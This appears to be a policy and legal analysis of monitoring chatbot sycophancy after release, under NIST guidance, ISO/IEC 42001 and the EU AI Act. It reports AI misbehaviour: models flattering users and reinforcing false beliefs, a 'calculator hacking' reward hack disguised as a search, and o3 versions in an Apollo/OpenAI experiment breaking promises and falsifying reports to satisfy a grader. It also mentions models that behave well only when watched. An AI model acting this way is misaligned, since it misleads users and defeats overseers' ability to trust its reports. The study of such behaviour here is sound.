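The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is good for events this rare, but a few were much worse. For replies that encourage dependence, the forecast was 10.6 per 100,000, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, but the actual rate was 32.1. The largest error was for calculator hacking, a reward hack in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the replay and the live system, and they expect to reduce them. A company that tested only before release would have missed both increases.

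### Why user ratings mislead

The cheapest way to monitor a chatbot is to count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but these tend to make flattery look like good quality. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the quality of flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher, and in two of the three experiments they were about 13 per cent more willing to return to the chatbot. Some described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair".

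Sharma, McCain and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it.

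Ratings can therefore pick up harm that the user notices before the conversation ends. They are nearly useless for detecting false beliefs, because a person who has just adopted one doesn't know it is false. Neither result proves that users would have rated a franker reply lower, since nobody showed the Claude users an alternative, and people who rate conversations may not be typical.

A company could ask users to rate a chatbot's sycophancy directly, since a thumbs-up button records only whether they liked the answer. In the experiment behind *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots for sycophancy and easily told the highly sycophantic ones from the others, so people can apparently recognise flattery when asked to look for it.

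Reward models don't necessarily solve the problem either. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to lead a model to take over the user's judgement. The replies it picked were about as likely to do this as replies chosen at random.

### Drift over long conversations

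Many tests consist of one question and one graded answer. But most of the distorted beliefs in the Claude study developed over repeated exchanges, in which the user looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built a larger claim on top. For example, a user might mention an unfamiliar car in the street, then a colleague's odd remark, and forty messages later a plot that connects them. Each reply may go only slightly further than the one before, and a tester who asked only the first question would see a sensible answer.

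Some researchers simulate the whole conversation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes Spiral-Bench, in which one model plays a user for 20 turns, starting from each of 30 opening prompts. A judge grades every reply on nine criteria, including whether it pushes back or reinforces a delusion. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes SYCON Bench, which records how soon and how often a model changes its position under sustained pressure. These tests can show a model's behavior drifting over a conversation, but their results depend on how well a model imitates a troubled person.

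OpenAI's replay method keeps the earlier part of a real conversation, however long, so the new model has to respond to a user who is already far into it. But the old model wrote the chatbot's earlier replies, so the method can't show whether the new model would have led the user to the same point. OpenAI tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in its estimates. This is some evidence that the limitation matters little, though most of the behaviours OpenAI tracked are visible in a single reply.

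OpenAI accepts that some risks emerge slowly. It says of a newer safeguard that signals can be "spread across messages", but the safeguard covers only self-harm and harm to others. The company has also announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Drift over weeks is even harder to measure. The Claude study looked at each conversation separately, so it could not follow a user who came back every evening for more reassurance.

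### Judging replies without an agreed answer

Deciding whether a user deserved agreement is easy for factual questions, such as whether antibiotics cure flu, and much harder for personal ones, such as whether to leave a partner. Cheng and colleagues used the verdicts of a Reddit forum's users, who have their own prejudices. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to assess more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations. These experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so a classifier that matched one of them perfectly would still often disagree with another.

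Researchers also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* separates uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and a chatbot could score high on one and low on another. The study of delusional spirals found "reflective summary", restating what the user has said, in 36.3 per cent of chatbot messages. It counts this as sycophantic, although good listeners do it too.

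One test of sycophancy doesn't require a known correct answer, because a chatbot that supports whichever option the user already prefers must be following the user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o on 30 decision tasks, with opening messages from users who leaned each way on every task. An AI rater scored how far the models agreed with the user and how much they flattered. On average, the models were rated sycophantic on both scales. This seems the most promising kind of test for a regulator, who would not have to take an official position on personal matters such as marriage. The test reveals a general tendency but can't establish that a particular reply misled a particular person.

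### What a detector's flags are worth

Suppose a company monitors a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, a rate close to Anthropic's figure for severe cases. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

- Of the 1,000 harmful conversations, the detector flags 950 and misses 50.
- Of the 999,000 harmless ones, it flags 9,990.
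- It therefore raises 10,940 flags, and only 950 of them, about 9 per cent, are correct.

The detector is accurate, but harmless conversations so outnumber harmful ones that even a small error rate makes most of its flags false. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A company that reported its raw flags as its rate of harm would overstate the harm about elevenfold.

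Reviewing 10,940 flags at five minutes each takes about 910 hours. A service with 100 million conversations a day would need more than 11,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. A stricter threshold would produce fewer flags but miss more harmful cases. The company could also pass the flags to a second detector. If that detector were equally accurate and made entirely independent mistakes, about 1,000 flags would remain, and 90 per cent of them would be correct. Two detectors built on similar models will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

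The 50 missed cases are harder to find than the wrong flags. To check that the detector catches 95 per cent of harmful conversations, reviewers have to search the ones it did not flag, where only about one in 20,000 is harmful. They could read thousands at random and find nothing. A company can estimate fairly easily how many of its flags are wrong, but it will struggle to learn how many harmful conversations it is missing, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

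Human review also intrudes on privacy. Reviewers read more than ten harmless conversations for every harmful one they correctly identify, and the topics that set off the detector (illness, relationships, faith) are the ones people least want strangers to read about. Anthropic's machine-written summaries reduce this intrusion, but the researchers noticed that the summaries were not always faithful to the conversations, and a summary of a group doesn't help anyone reach the person at risk.

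Privacy rules also limit which conversations a company can study. OpenAI's replays use only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. They exclude temporary chats, business accounts and all API traffic. If the pharmacy chain's flu chatbot ran on an OpenAI model through the API, none of its conversations would be in the sample, and the chain would have to do its own monitoring. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so its researchers had to use conversations that users had rated to study trends over a year.

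OpenAI tested whether outside auditors, who have less data, could replay about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, instead of private traffic. The estimates were still useful, though they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But people who volunteer their chats for publication may leave out the sensitive ones, where flattery appears to do the most harm.

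### Models that follow the grader

All these methods judge a model by what it writes. That may not be enough if a model behaves well only because it expects good behaviour to score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeking model adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores its outputs. Reward hacking is one possible result, but a reward-seeking model behaves identically to a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

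The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, told the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then took a coding test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The first copy would keep its promise more often if the model followed the leadership's preferences, and the second would if it followed the grader's.

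The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. With an early version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 40 per cent of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty did so 24 per cent of the time. With a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

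The same method worked on trivial habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The results changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. Reward hacking and reward-seeking also appear to go together. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 86 in a version that other researchers had trained to reward-hack.

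The public never used these versions of o3, and safety training might have reduced the effect. The rise was also weak or uncertain on some of the coding tests. The experiment therefore doesn't show that deployed chatbots are reward-seekers, but it means a good record under monitoring has two possible explanations, and reading more transcripts may not settle which is right. OpenAI adds that some of its checks rely on a model's written reasoning and may stop working if future models reason less legibly.

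Højmark and colleagues could examine more than the transcripts because they could retrain the model. A developer can do the same, but a pharmacy chain that rents a model through an API usually can't, and neither can a regulator unless the law gives it access.

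## The voluntary US framework from NIST

Researchers can now measure flattery in deployed chatbots, but no general US law requires companies to do so. The nearest thing to a national rule is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 and companies may adopt voluntarily, in whole or in part. NIST wrote it for all kinds of AI systems and for the organisations that design, deploy, evaluate or acquire them, so both the pharmacy chain and the laboratory behind its flu chatbot could use it.

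### What a company should do after release

The framework has four functions: govern (set policies and assign roles), map (work out how people will use the system and what could go wrong), measure the risks, and manage them. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides these functions into numbered items and says the items are not a checklist.

Under Measure 2.4, a company monitors the "functionality and behavior" of its system in production. The word "behavior" is important because a chatbot can function well, staying online and answering promptly, while flattering everyone. But the measure covers only what the company identified in the map function. If the company didn't list flattery there, it can follow Measure 2.4 without ever looking for it.

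Measure 3.1 partly closes this gap. Under it, companies should have staff and methods in place to track unanticipated and emergent risks, based on how the system performs in use. The GPT-4o update was a good example of such a risk, since each of its components had looked beneficial on its own. Under Measure 3.2, companies should consider other ways to track a risk when no metric for it exists yet. Measure 3.3 calls for a process for users to report problems, but this will help less with sycophancy because users seldom complain when a system agrees with them.

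Under Manage 2.4, a company should have the means to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and specific people should know that they are responsible for doing so. Whether flattery meets this test depends on how the company described the intended use. OpenAI's Model Spec ruled out sycophancy, so the April 2025 update clearly met it. If a company had promised only an "engaging" assistant, it would be hard to show that flattery was inconsistent with the intended use. Companies can avoid this problem by writing down system requirements, as Map 1.6 recommends. NIST's example is "the system shall respect the privacy of its users", and a company could similarly require that the system not abandon correct answers without new evidence.

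Under Manage 4.1, companies should have a post-deployment monitoring plan that covers user input, appeals and overrides, incident response, recovery, decommissioning and change management. Change management is probably the most useful part for addressing sycophancy, because there is evidence that adding stored user profiles can make a model more sycophantic without retraining. A company that treated a new memory feature as a change to the model's behaviour would test for sycophancy again before switching the feature on. Under Govern 1.7, companies should also phase systems out without increasing risks, which is relevant to users who had grown attached to GPT-4o.

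In the playbook that accompanies the framework, NIST suggests tracking the rate and severity of bugs, the time to respond and the time to repair. These measures make sense only once somebody has logged a behaviour as a bug.

Nearly all of these items concern process. They require a company that adopts them to monitor its AI systems and be able to act on problems, but they don't specify how much flattery would require it to act.

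### The revision

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is still the current version. According to the notice on the framework, the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. None of those instructions concerned monitoring after release.

On 9 December 2026 NIST published a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, now the title of NIST's topic page on AI. Despite its name, the draft also covers systems that are not smarter than people. It keeps the four functions.

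### Over-reliance and emotional attachment

In July 2024 NIST added a companion document, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, for systems that generate text, images and other content. It describes 12 risks that such systems create or make worse. One of them, "human-AI configuration", covers arrangements and interactions that can lead to problems such as automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) and "overreliance on, or emotional entanglement with" the system. Stanford Law School's *Emotional Entanglement in Generative AI* (2024) singled out this risk while the profile was still a draft.

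Over-reliance and attachment are effects on users, and flattery is one possible cause. A company could follow the profile by estimating how many of its users seem too attached, as OpenAI has done, without testing whether its chatbot flatters them. The estimate would still be useful, since people can become attached to a chatbot that never flatters. But it would miss the flu patient, who came away from one short conversation with a false belief.

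The profile lists false answers as a separate risk, which NIST calls confabulation. Someone at the pharmacy chain might well classify the flu answer as confabulation and try to fix it by giving the chatbot better medical references. This wouldn't help much, because the chatbot had the right answer before the user objected.

The profile also suggests actions for each part of the framework. NIST recommends that, after release, companies monitor generative systems regularly, publish reports on performance and feedback, rehearse their response to harmful output, and check that the people who handle reported issues can evaluate the system. Anthropic's published sycophancy rates are roughly the kind of report NIST recommends.

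### Six kinds of monitoring

NIST next asked practitioners what makes monitoring difficult. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a larger consortium. Rao and colleagues combined the notes with excerpts from 87 papers and published the result in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They sorted the material into six categories, drafted with some help from three language models and revised after participants commented.

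| Category | What a company measures | Team that would probably do it |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Engineering |
| Operational | Whether the service stays available and consistent | Infrastructure |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and the quality of the output | Product or user research |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Security |
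| Compliance | Whether the system meets laws, standards and guidelines | Legal |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing | Policy, or nobody |

The third column is an inference from how technology companies usually organise themselves. NIST does not assign the categories to teams.

Rao and colleagues list sycophancy with hallucination, security exploits and false claims as a problem that people have reported after deployment. They also record participants asking how to monitor "dark design patterns" such as sycophancy and anthropomorphisation, a question they class under human factors. A dark pattern is normally a design that steers users against their own interests, such as a subscription made deliberately hard to cancel. The term fits a company that makes its chatbot flattering to keep people talking. It fits the GPT-4o update badly, because OpenAI did not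 set out to produce the flattery. A manager who knows that nobody designed a system to flatter may conclude that there is nothing to monitor.

The phrase also comes from a participant quoted in workshop notes, and NIST reported the question without answering it. Federal guidance now acknowledges that sycophancy needs monitoring but gives no method.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the paper excerpts, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. The literature search stopped at June 2025, before the largest studies of flattery in real conversations, so part of that gap has since closed.

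### Who in the company is responsible

Deceptive behaviour is the only barrier that Rao and colleagues list as specific to their security category. One source they cite warns that a model could behave well when it detects monitoring and pursue other goals when it doesn't. A summary on NIST's website, *New Report*, describes methods for detecting such behaviour as "underexplored".

This arrangement makes some sense because security staff are used to looking for deliberate concealment, whereas user researchers mostly trust what they observe. But NIST defines security monitoring by attacks and misuse, and a deceptive model involves neither. A security team that took the definition literally would watch for intruders and malicious users, which is similar to the focus of OpenAI's safety evaluations in April 2025.

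Splitting the two failures also separates problems that can share a cause. Suppose the flu chatbot has learned to say whatever its grader rewards. It agrees with users because raters liked agreement, and it stands firm during tests because testers reward firmness. The product team sees satisfied customers, the security team sees no attack, and the chatbot passes engineering's regular tests. Each team has done its own monitoring properly, but they would need to compare their results to find the problem, and nobody has done so.

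Reward hacking has no obvious place in the scheme. It might count as a functionality problem, since the system isn't doing what its developer intended, but functionality is usually judged by test scores, and a model that games the test will score well.

A company can repair this fairly cheaply. Govern 2.1 already includes clear, documented roles and lines of communication. One named person could be responsible for behavioural failures across all the categories, with access to each team's data and the authority to use the off switch. Without such a person, the company has no internal answer to two questions that Rao and colleagues record from the workshops: who has to fix an incident, and who has the power to act on a finding.

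The division of responsibilities between companies is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a later event with more than 400 participants, still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

NIST's newer guidance mostly concerns security. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. In October, NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices cover incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator has set. The document recommends that companies monitor for such actions,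 keep evidence, shut the activity down, notify the government and share information publicly.

An agent that rewrites its tests or disables a monitor could meet that definition, so a fairly full response plan now covers some deception and reward hacking. The plan is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. A flattering reply would rarely meet the definition because it doesn't bypass any control.

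### What stands in the way

Participants at the 2025 workshops said that companies often have no baseline for a deployed system and have not agreed how large a deviation should trigger a review. Suppose the flu chatbot gives up a correct answer in 4 per cent of disputed conversations in March and 6 per cent in April. The increase could be a serious deterioration or ordinary variation, and even the March rate might have been unacceptable. Unless the company measured the rate before release and set a limit in advance, people who want to act will have to argue from impressions, as OpenAI's testers did.

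A second obstacle is the lack of ground truth, a set of answers known to be correct. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that, after deployment, these answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. The pharmacy chain is better off than most, because pharmacists can check what its chatbot says about antibiotics. A general chatbot's marriage advice can't be checked the same way, although testers can partly make up for this by checking whether the chatbot supports whichever side the user already prefers.

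Privacy limits both what a company can read and what it can share. Timestamps, for example, can identify someone even after the company removes the name. The problem is worse when two companies each hold part of the information. The pharmacy chain has the conversations, and the laboratory knows what it changed in the model, but privacy promises to business customers may prevent them from combining what they have. Participants also said that vendors' rapid releases were hard to keep up with. The chain might therefore learn from its customers that the chatbot's character has changed.

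Human review is expensive, and participants thought that either monitoring must become cheap enough to be practical or companies must be willing to pay more for it. Some said there is no reason to build monitoring unless customers want it. A pharmacy chain might pay for monitoring to avoid dangerous advice, but individual users who enjoy a flattering chatbot are much less likely to pay for a tool that detects the flattery.

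Weak incentives to report are probably the hardest barrier to remove, and voluntary guidance can do little to strengthen them. Participants said that companies have little reason to disclose incidents, and the literature mentions legal exposure and trade secrets as reasons not to. A company that measures sycophancy in its own systems creates a record that a claimant could later use against it, and it can avoid creating that record by not measuring.

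Ordinary incident reports don't suit this failure either. One participant complained that incident monitoring depends on news coverage, and Rao and colleagues cite a paper that raises the problem of recording harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them. The GPT-4o update became news because its sycophancy was so obvious. A slightly flattering model that moved a million users a little further into their existing opinions might never produce an incident worth reporting.

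### The monitoring clauses of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, addresses many of the same topics as the NIST framework but is stricter. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. Outside auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, but not against the NIST framework.

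NIST has published a crosswalk that matches its items to the standard's final draft. It matches Measure 2.4, on monitoring behaviour in production, to clause 9.1, on monitoring, measurement, analysis and evaluation, and to two controls, one on operating and monitoring the system and one on recording event logs. It matches the items on user reports to controls on external reporting and communicating incidents, and the items on third parties to controls on suppliers and allocating responsibilities. These last controls would push the pharmacy chain and the laboratory to settle who watches for what.

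The logging control may matter more than it sounds, because without a record of what its chatbot told customers, the chain could not find out how many had received the advice about leftover tablets.

The standard is also firmer on correction. A company that finds a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, must correct it, look for the cause and keep evidence of what it did. Under clause 9.1, however, the company decides what to monitor and how. A chatbot's flattery counts as a nonconformity mainly if the company has adopted a requirement that flattery breaches. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a company has a working process, but weak evidence of how its chatbot responds when a user disagrees with it.

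### How voluntary texts gain legal force

A company can bind itself to any of these documents by contract, but the effect depends heavily on the wording. If the pharmacy chain's contract only requires the laboratory to "follow the NIST framework", the laboratory can easily show that it complied, because the framework lets users choose the parts that suit them. A more useful clause would require notice before each model update and set a maximum failure rate on a named test in which simulated patients object to correct answers.

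Supervisors can give companies a reason to negotiate such clauses. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (2026), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework in November for examining how banks use AI, including in customer service. The framework has separate components on performance monitoring and on the risks of relying on vendors. A bank that uses a vendor's chatbot will struggle to satisfy an examiner on either point if the vendor discloses nothing.

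Government purchasing works in a similar way. Rao and colleagues note that M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, sets continuous monitoring requirements for federal agencies. The memorandum doesn't bind their suppliers, but an agency that has to monitor a chatbot needs logs, test results and notice of changes, and should demand them before it signs the contract.

Some state laws reward companies for following voluntary frameworks. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intent to encourage people to harm themselves or others or to commit crimes. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Because the act refers to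 the latest version, NIST can change the defence by revising the profile. The defence gives companies a good reason to adopt the profile but little reason to check for sycophancy, because a chatbot that encourages self-harm as an unintended side effect of its training doesn't violate the ban.

Courts may also use voluntary texts such as the framework to decide what a reasonably careful company would have done. A claimant could argue that a chatbot company fell short of the framework, and the company could answer that it followed every item. The consultancy KPMG similarly thinks regulators and others may treat a NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity as a benchmark of diligence, although the draft is voluntary.

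Neither argument would settle a case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court ruled that a whole industry can lag in adopting a precaution that is available and cheap. Researchers published tests for sycophancy in 2023, and running one costs very little compared with training a model. If a chatbot company had never run such a test, a court might give little weight to its compliance with the NIST framework.

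## The EU rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act requires much of what NIST recommends. Companies will have to manage risks, keep logs, declare how accurate their systems are, monitor them in use and correct them. But these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and most start in December 2027 at the earliest. None mentions flattery, so whether they cover it depends largely on how the word "errors" is interpreted in Article 15, which deals with accuracy and robustness.

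The Act's list of high-risk uses includes marking schoolwork, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring as an example. The list does not include advice about antibiotics, so the pharmacy's flu chatbot would make a poor test case, though it might qualify as medical software under separate product rules. Suppose instead that a company sells software that marks school essays, and that the software often raises a mark when a pupil objects to it in a chat window.

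### What the declared accuracy hides

The company tests its software on essays that examiners have already marked, and the software gives the correct mark 90 per cent of the time. No pupil argues with it during these tests. A school then uses it on 1,000 essays.

- The software marks 900 essays correctly and 100 wrongly.
- One pupil in five objects, whether or not the mark was right. These pupils challenge 180 correct marks and 20 wrong ones.
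- The software abandons 30 per cent of the correct marks that pupils challenge, which is 54.
- That leaves 846 correct marks, an accuracy of 84.6 per cent, if the software puts none of the wrong marks right.

Even if the system corrected all 20 of the wrong marks that pupils challenged, its accuracy would reach only 86.6 per cent. Accuracy drops only on the disputed essays, where 126 of the 200 final marks (63 per cent) are correct. The company still declares an accuracy of 90 per cent. That figure is correct for its tests, but the school cannot use it to judge how accurate the marks are after pupils argue.

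Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification say human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Under the draft, a company whose system marks students' work therefore can't avoid the duties by asking a teacher to approve each mark.

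The company is the provider and the school is the deployer. If the company built its software on an AI laboratory's model, it is still the provider, and the company and the laboratory must agree in writing on what information and technical access the laboratory will supply.

Even a school that simply uses a general chatbot to mark essays may become a provider, because it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose. If it does, the chatbot's developer must, among other things, tell the school about "known limitations and failure modes", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026. Those would surely include a known tendency to flatter. But the developer has none of these duties if it has clearly specified, perhaps just in a line in the terms of use, that nobody is to turn its system into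 a high-risk one.

### Risks, logs and the teacher

Article 9 requires the company to manage risks throughout the software's life. The steps on the European Commission's *Article 9* page include identifying known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimating the risks from foreseeable misuse, and evaluating further risks that monitoring reveals. In a school, it is clearly foreseeable that pupils will argue about their marks. The company must also consider whether its software is likely to harm people under 18.

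It is harder to say whether unearned marks are a risk of the listed kind. They don't endanger health or safety, but they could affect fundamental rights, which include education and freedom from discrimination. Suppose half the pupils belong to an ethnic minority, and 10 per cent of them object to their marks, compared with 30 per cent of the others. About 14 minority pupils and 40 others would then receive unearned marks, even though the software has no data on ethnicity. The company could discover this disparity only by looking at who objects. If every group objected equally often, the risk to fundamental rights would be much harder to establish.

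Under Article 12, the software must be able to record events automatically, so that the company and the school can identify risks and monitor how it works. The Act does not list the events that marking software has to record. If the log contained only final marks, nobody could tell from it which 54 marks had been raised, or that accuracy had fallen. A useful log would contain the first mark, the pupil's objection and the final mark. The company and the school must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, so if someone complains in March about an exam from the previous June, the logs may already have been deleted.

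Article 14 requires the company to design the software so that the teacher who oversees it can understand its limits, override it and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The design must help the teacher stay aware of automation bias, the excessive trust in machines that NIST's profile also mentions.

A warning about automation bias probably won't achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article on this provision, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A teacher with 120 marks to approve before the end of lunch will probably approve them all, and a screen that shows only final marks gives the teacher no reason to question any of them. If the screen showed that the software had raised a mark from 11 to 14 after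 the pupil called it unfair, the teacher might well read the essay.

Automation bias, where a person defers to the software, is different from flattery, where the software adjusts its output to suit a person. Both can affect a single mark, when the software adjusts the mark to suit the pupil and the teacher then trusts the software. Article 14 deals with the teacher's trust, so the company could comply with it without making the software any less likely to flatter the pupil.

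### Whether giving way is an "error"

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Its fourth paragraph requires them to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings, and particularly when they result from "interaction with natural persons or other systems" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Recital 75, one of the recitals that explain the Act's aims, more broadly describes resilience against "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" that may result from limitations in the system or its environment (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 75*).

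Lawyers have written little about these words. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) remarks on how little attention the topic has received. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that the Act underspecifies both what robustness means and how to assess it. No court has interpreted the paragraph, because it does not apply yet. An authority that wanted to use it against the marking software would have to argue roughly as follows:

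1. When the software abandons a correct mark although the pupil has offered no new evidence, it makes an error or behaves inconsistently.
2. This happens within the system, through its interaction with a person.
3. The company could have made the software more resilient.
4. The software therefore breaches Article 15.

The claim about interaction is the easiest to defend because it almost repeats the text. The drafters may have been thinking of people entering the wrong data, but they didn't limit the wording to that case.

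The company can best argue that giving in to a pupil is not an "error", because the software works as built. Training rewarded answers that users liked, and pupils like higher marks. Shapira and colleagues took a similar view of reward models. The rest of the legal paragraph gives the company some support, since it suggests achieving robustness through "technical redundancy solutions" such as backups. These help when a component breaks down, but a backup copy of the marking software would give in to the same pupil.

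But the same reasoning would apply to a calculator that its maker had wired to show 2 + 2 = 5. It would work as built, and people would still call the answer an error. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and software for marking essays fails at that purpose when it gives the wrong mark, whatever the cause.

Recital 75 also supports the authority's argument, because "undesirable behaviour" arising from "limitations within the systems" describes flattery well. The recital is not enough on its own, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. But courts do use recitals to interpret unclear words, and "errors" is unclear enough for that. A recital in the 2026 amendment lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements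 address, which confirms that the requirements cover more than crashes. The company could answer, though, that software which regularly gives in to pupils is predictable.

The authority may do better to rely on the word "inconsistencies", because the same essay receives one mark before the objection and another after it. This is a problem even when examiners disagree about which mark is right, as they often do with essays. The company could reply that human examiners also change marks on appeal, but an examiner should have a reason that relates to the essay. If the pupil points to a paragraph that the software misread, the software should change the mark. A tester would therefore have to use objections that contain no new information, such as "I worked really hard on this".

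#### Who decides what the software is for

The company can also argue that the provider gets to define its software's purpose. If the technical documentation says the purpose is to give pupils "motivating feedback and a mark they accept", the software fulfils that purpose each time it gives in to a pupil.

The Act limits this move. Sales materials count towards the intended purpose, so if the company advertised accurate marking to schools, an authority can hold it to that claim. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* page adds that systems should meet an appropriate level of accuracy in light of their purpose and of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which one company does not control. The software is high-risk because it evaluates what pupils have learned. If the company disclaimed that purpose, it might escape the high-risk duties, but a school that kept using the software for marks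 could become the provider, and few schools would want to buy it on those terms. As long as the company sells the software for marking, it will struggle to argue that the mark need not reflect the essay. The argument would work much better for a tutoring app that promised only encouragement.

Article 15 expressly covers errors that arise through interaction with people, and it applies together with Article 14, which addresses human over-reliance and not the model's conduct. The further objection that legislators could have written a provision like Article 14 for models that defer to people, had they wanted to regulate them, is therefore not very convincing. In this case, the teacher whom Article 14 equips to guard against over-reliance isn't part of the conversation in which the mark changes.

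#### How resilient is "as resilient as possible"?

The Act sets no number for "as resilient as possible", so an authority would have to show what else the company could have done. This is fairly easy for the marking software, because the company could stop it from changing marks in the chat and send objections to a teacher. Recital 75 mentions a similar measure, a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation when it detects certain anomalies.

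It would be harder if the software had to settle objections by itself. Training it to reject every objection would restore the 90 per cent accuracy, but the 20 pupils who rightly challenged a wrong mark would be left with it. A reasonable standard would have to count both the objections wrongly accepted and those wrongly rejected.

The authority's reading therefore seems more likely than not to succeed for software like this, because examiners can usually say what the right mark was. The argument is much weaker for systems that give praise or personal advice, because there is often no right answer.

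#### The simpler case against the 90 per cent

Even without winning the argument about errors, an authority may be able to rely on the rules about disclosing accuracy. The company must state its software's accuracy, and the metrics it used, in the instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy. A pupil's objection is such a circumstance, because it reduces accuracy from 90 to 63 per cent on the essays concerned. Providers are also urged in Recital 74 to avoid misleading statements about these figures.

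The company could answer that Article 15 does not prescribe a metric, and that 90 per cent is an honest result on the one it chose. That might excuse the figure, but not the failure to mention objections in the instructions. An authority would probably start with this omission, since it would only have to show that the instructions were incomplete. The remedy could be disappointing, though, because the company might just add a sentence declaring an accuracy of 84.6 per cent when a fifth of pupils object. That would inform schools but leave the software unchanged.

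Another rule in Article 15 could apply if the software continues to learn after release. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. If the marking software were trained on its own final marks, including the 54 raised ones, it could learn to give similar essays higher marks, and next year's pupils might receive inflated marks without asking. This is close to what happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' ratings. The rule may not cover a company that retrains its software in-house once a year, because that software does not learn while it is in use.

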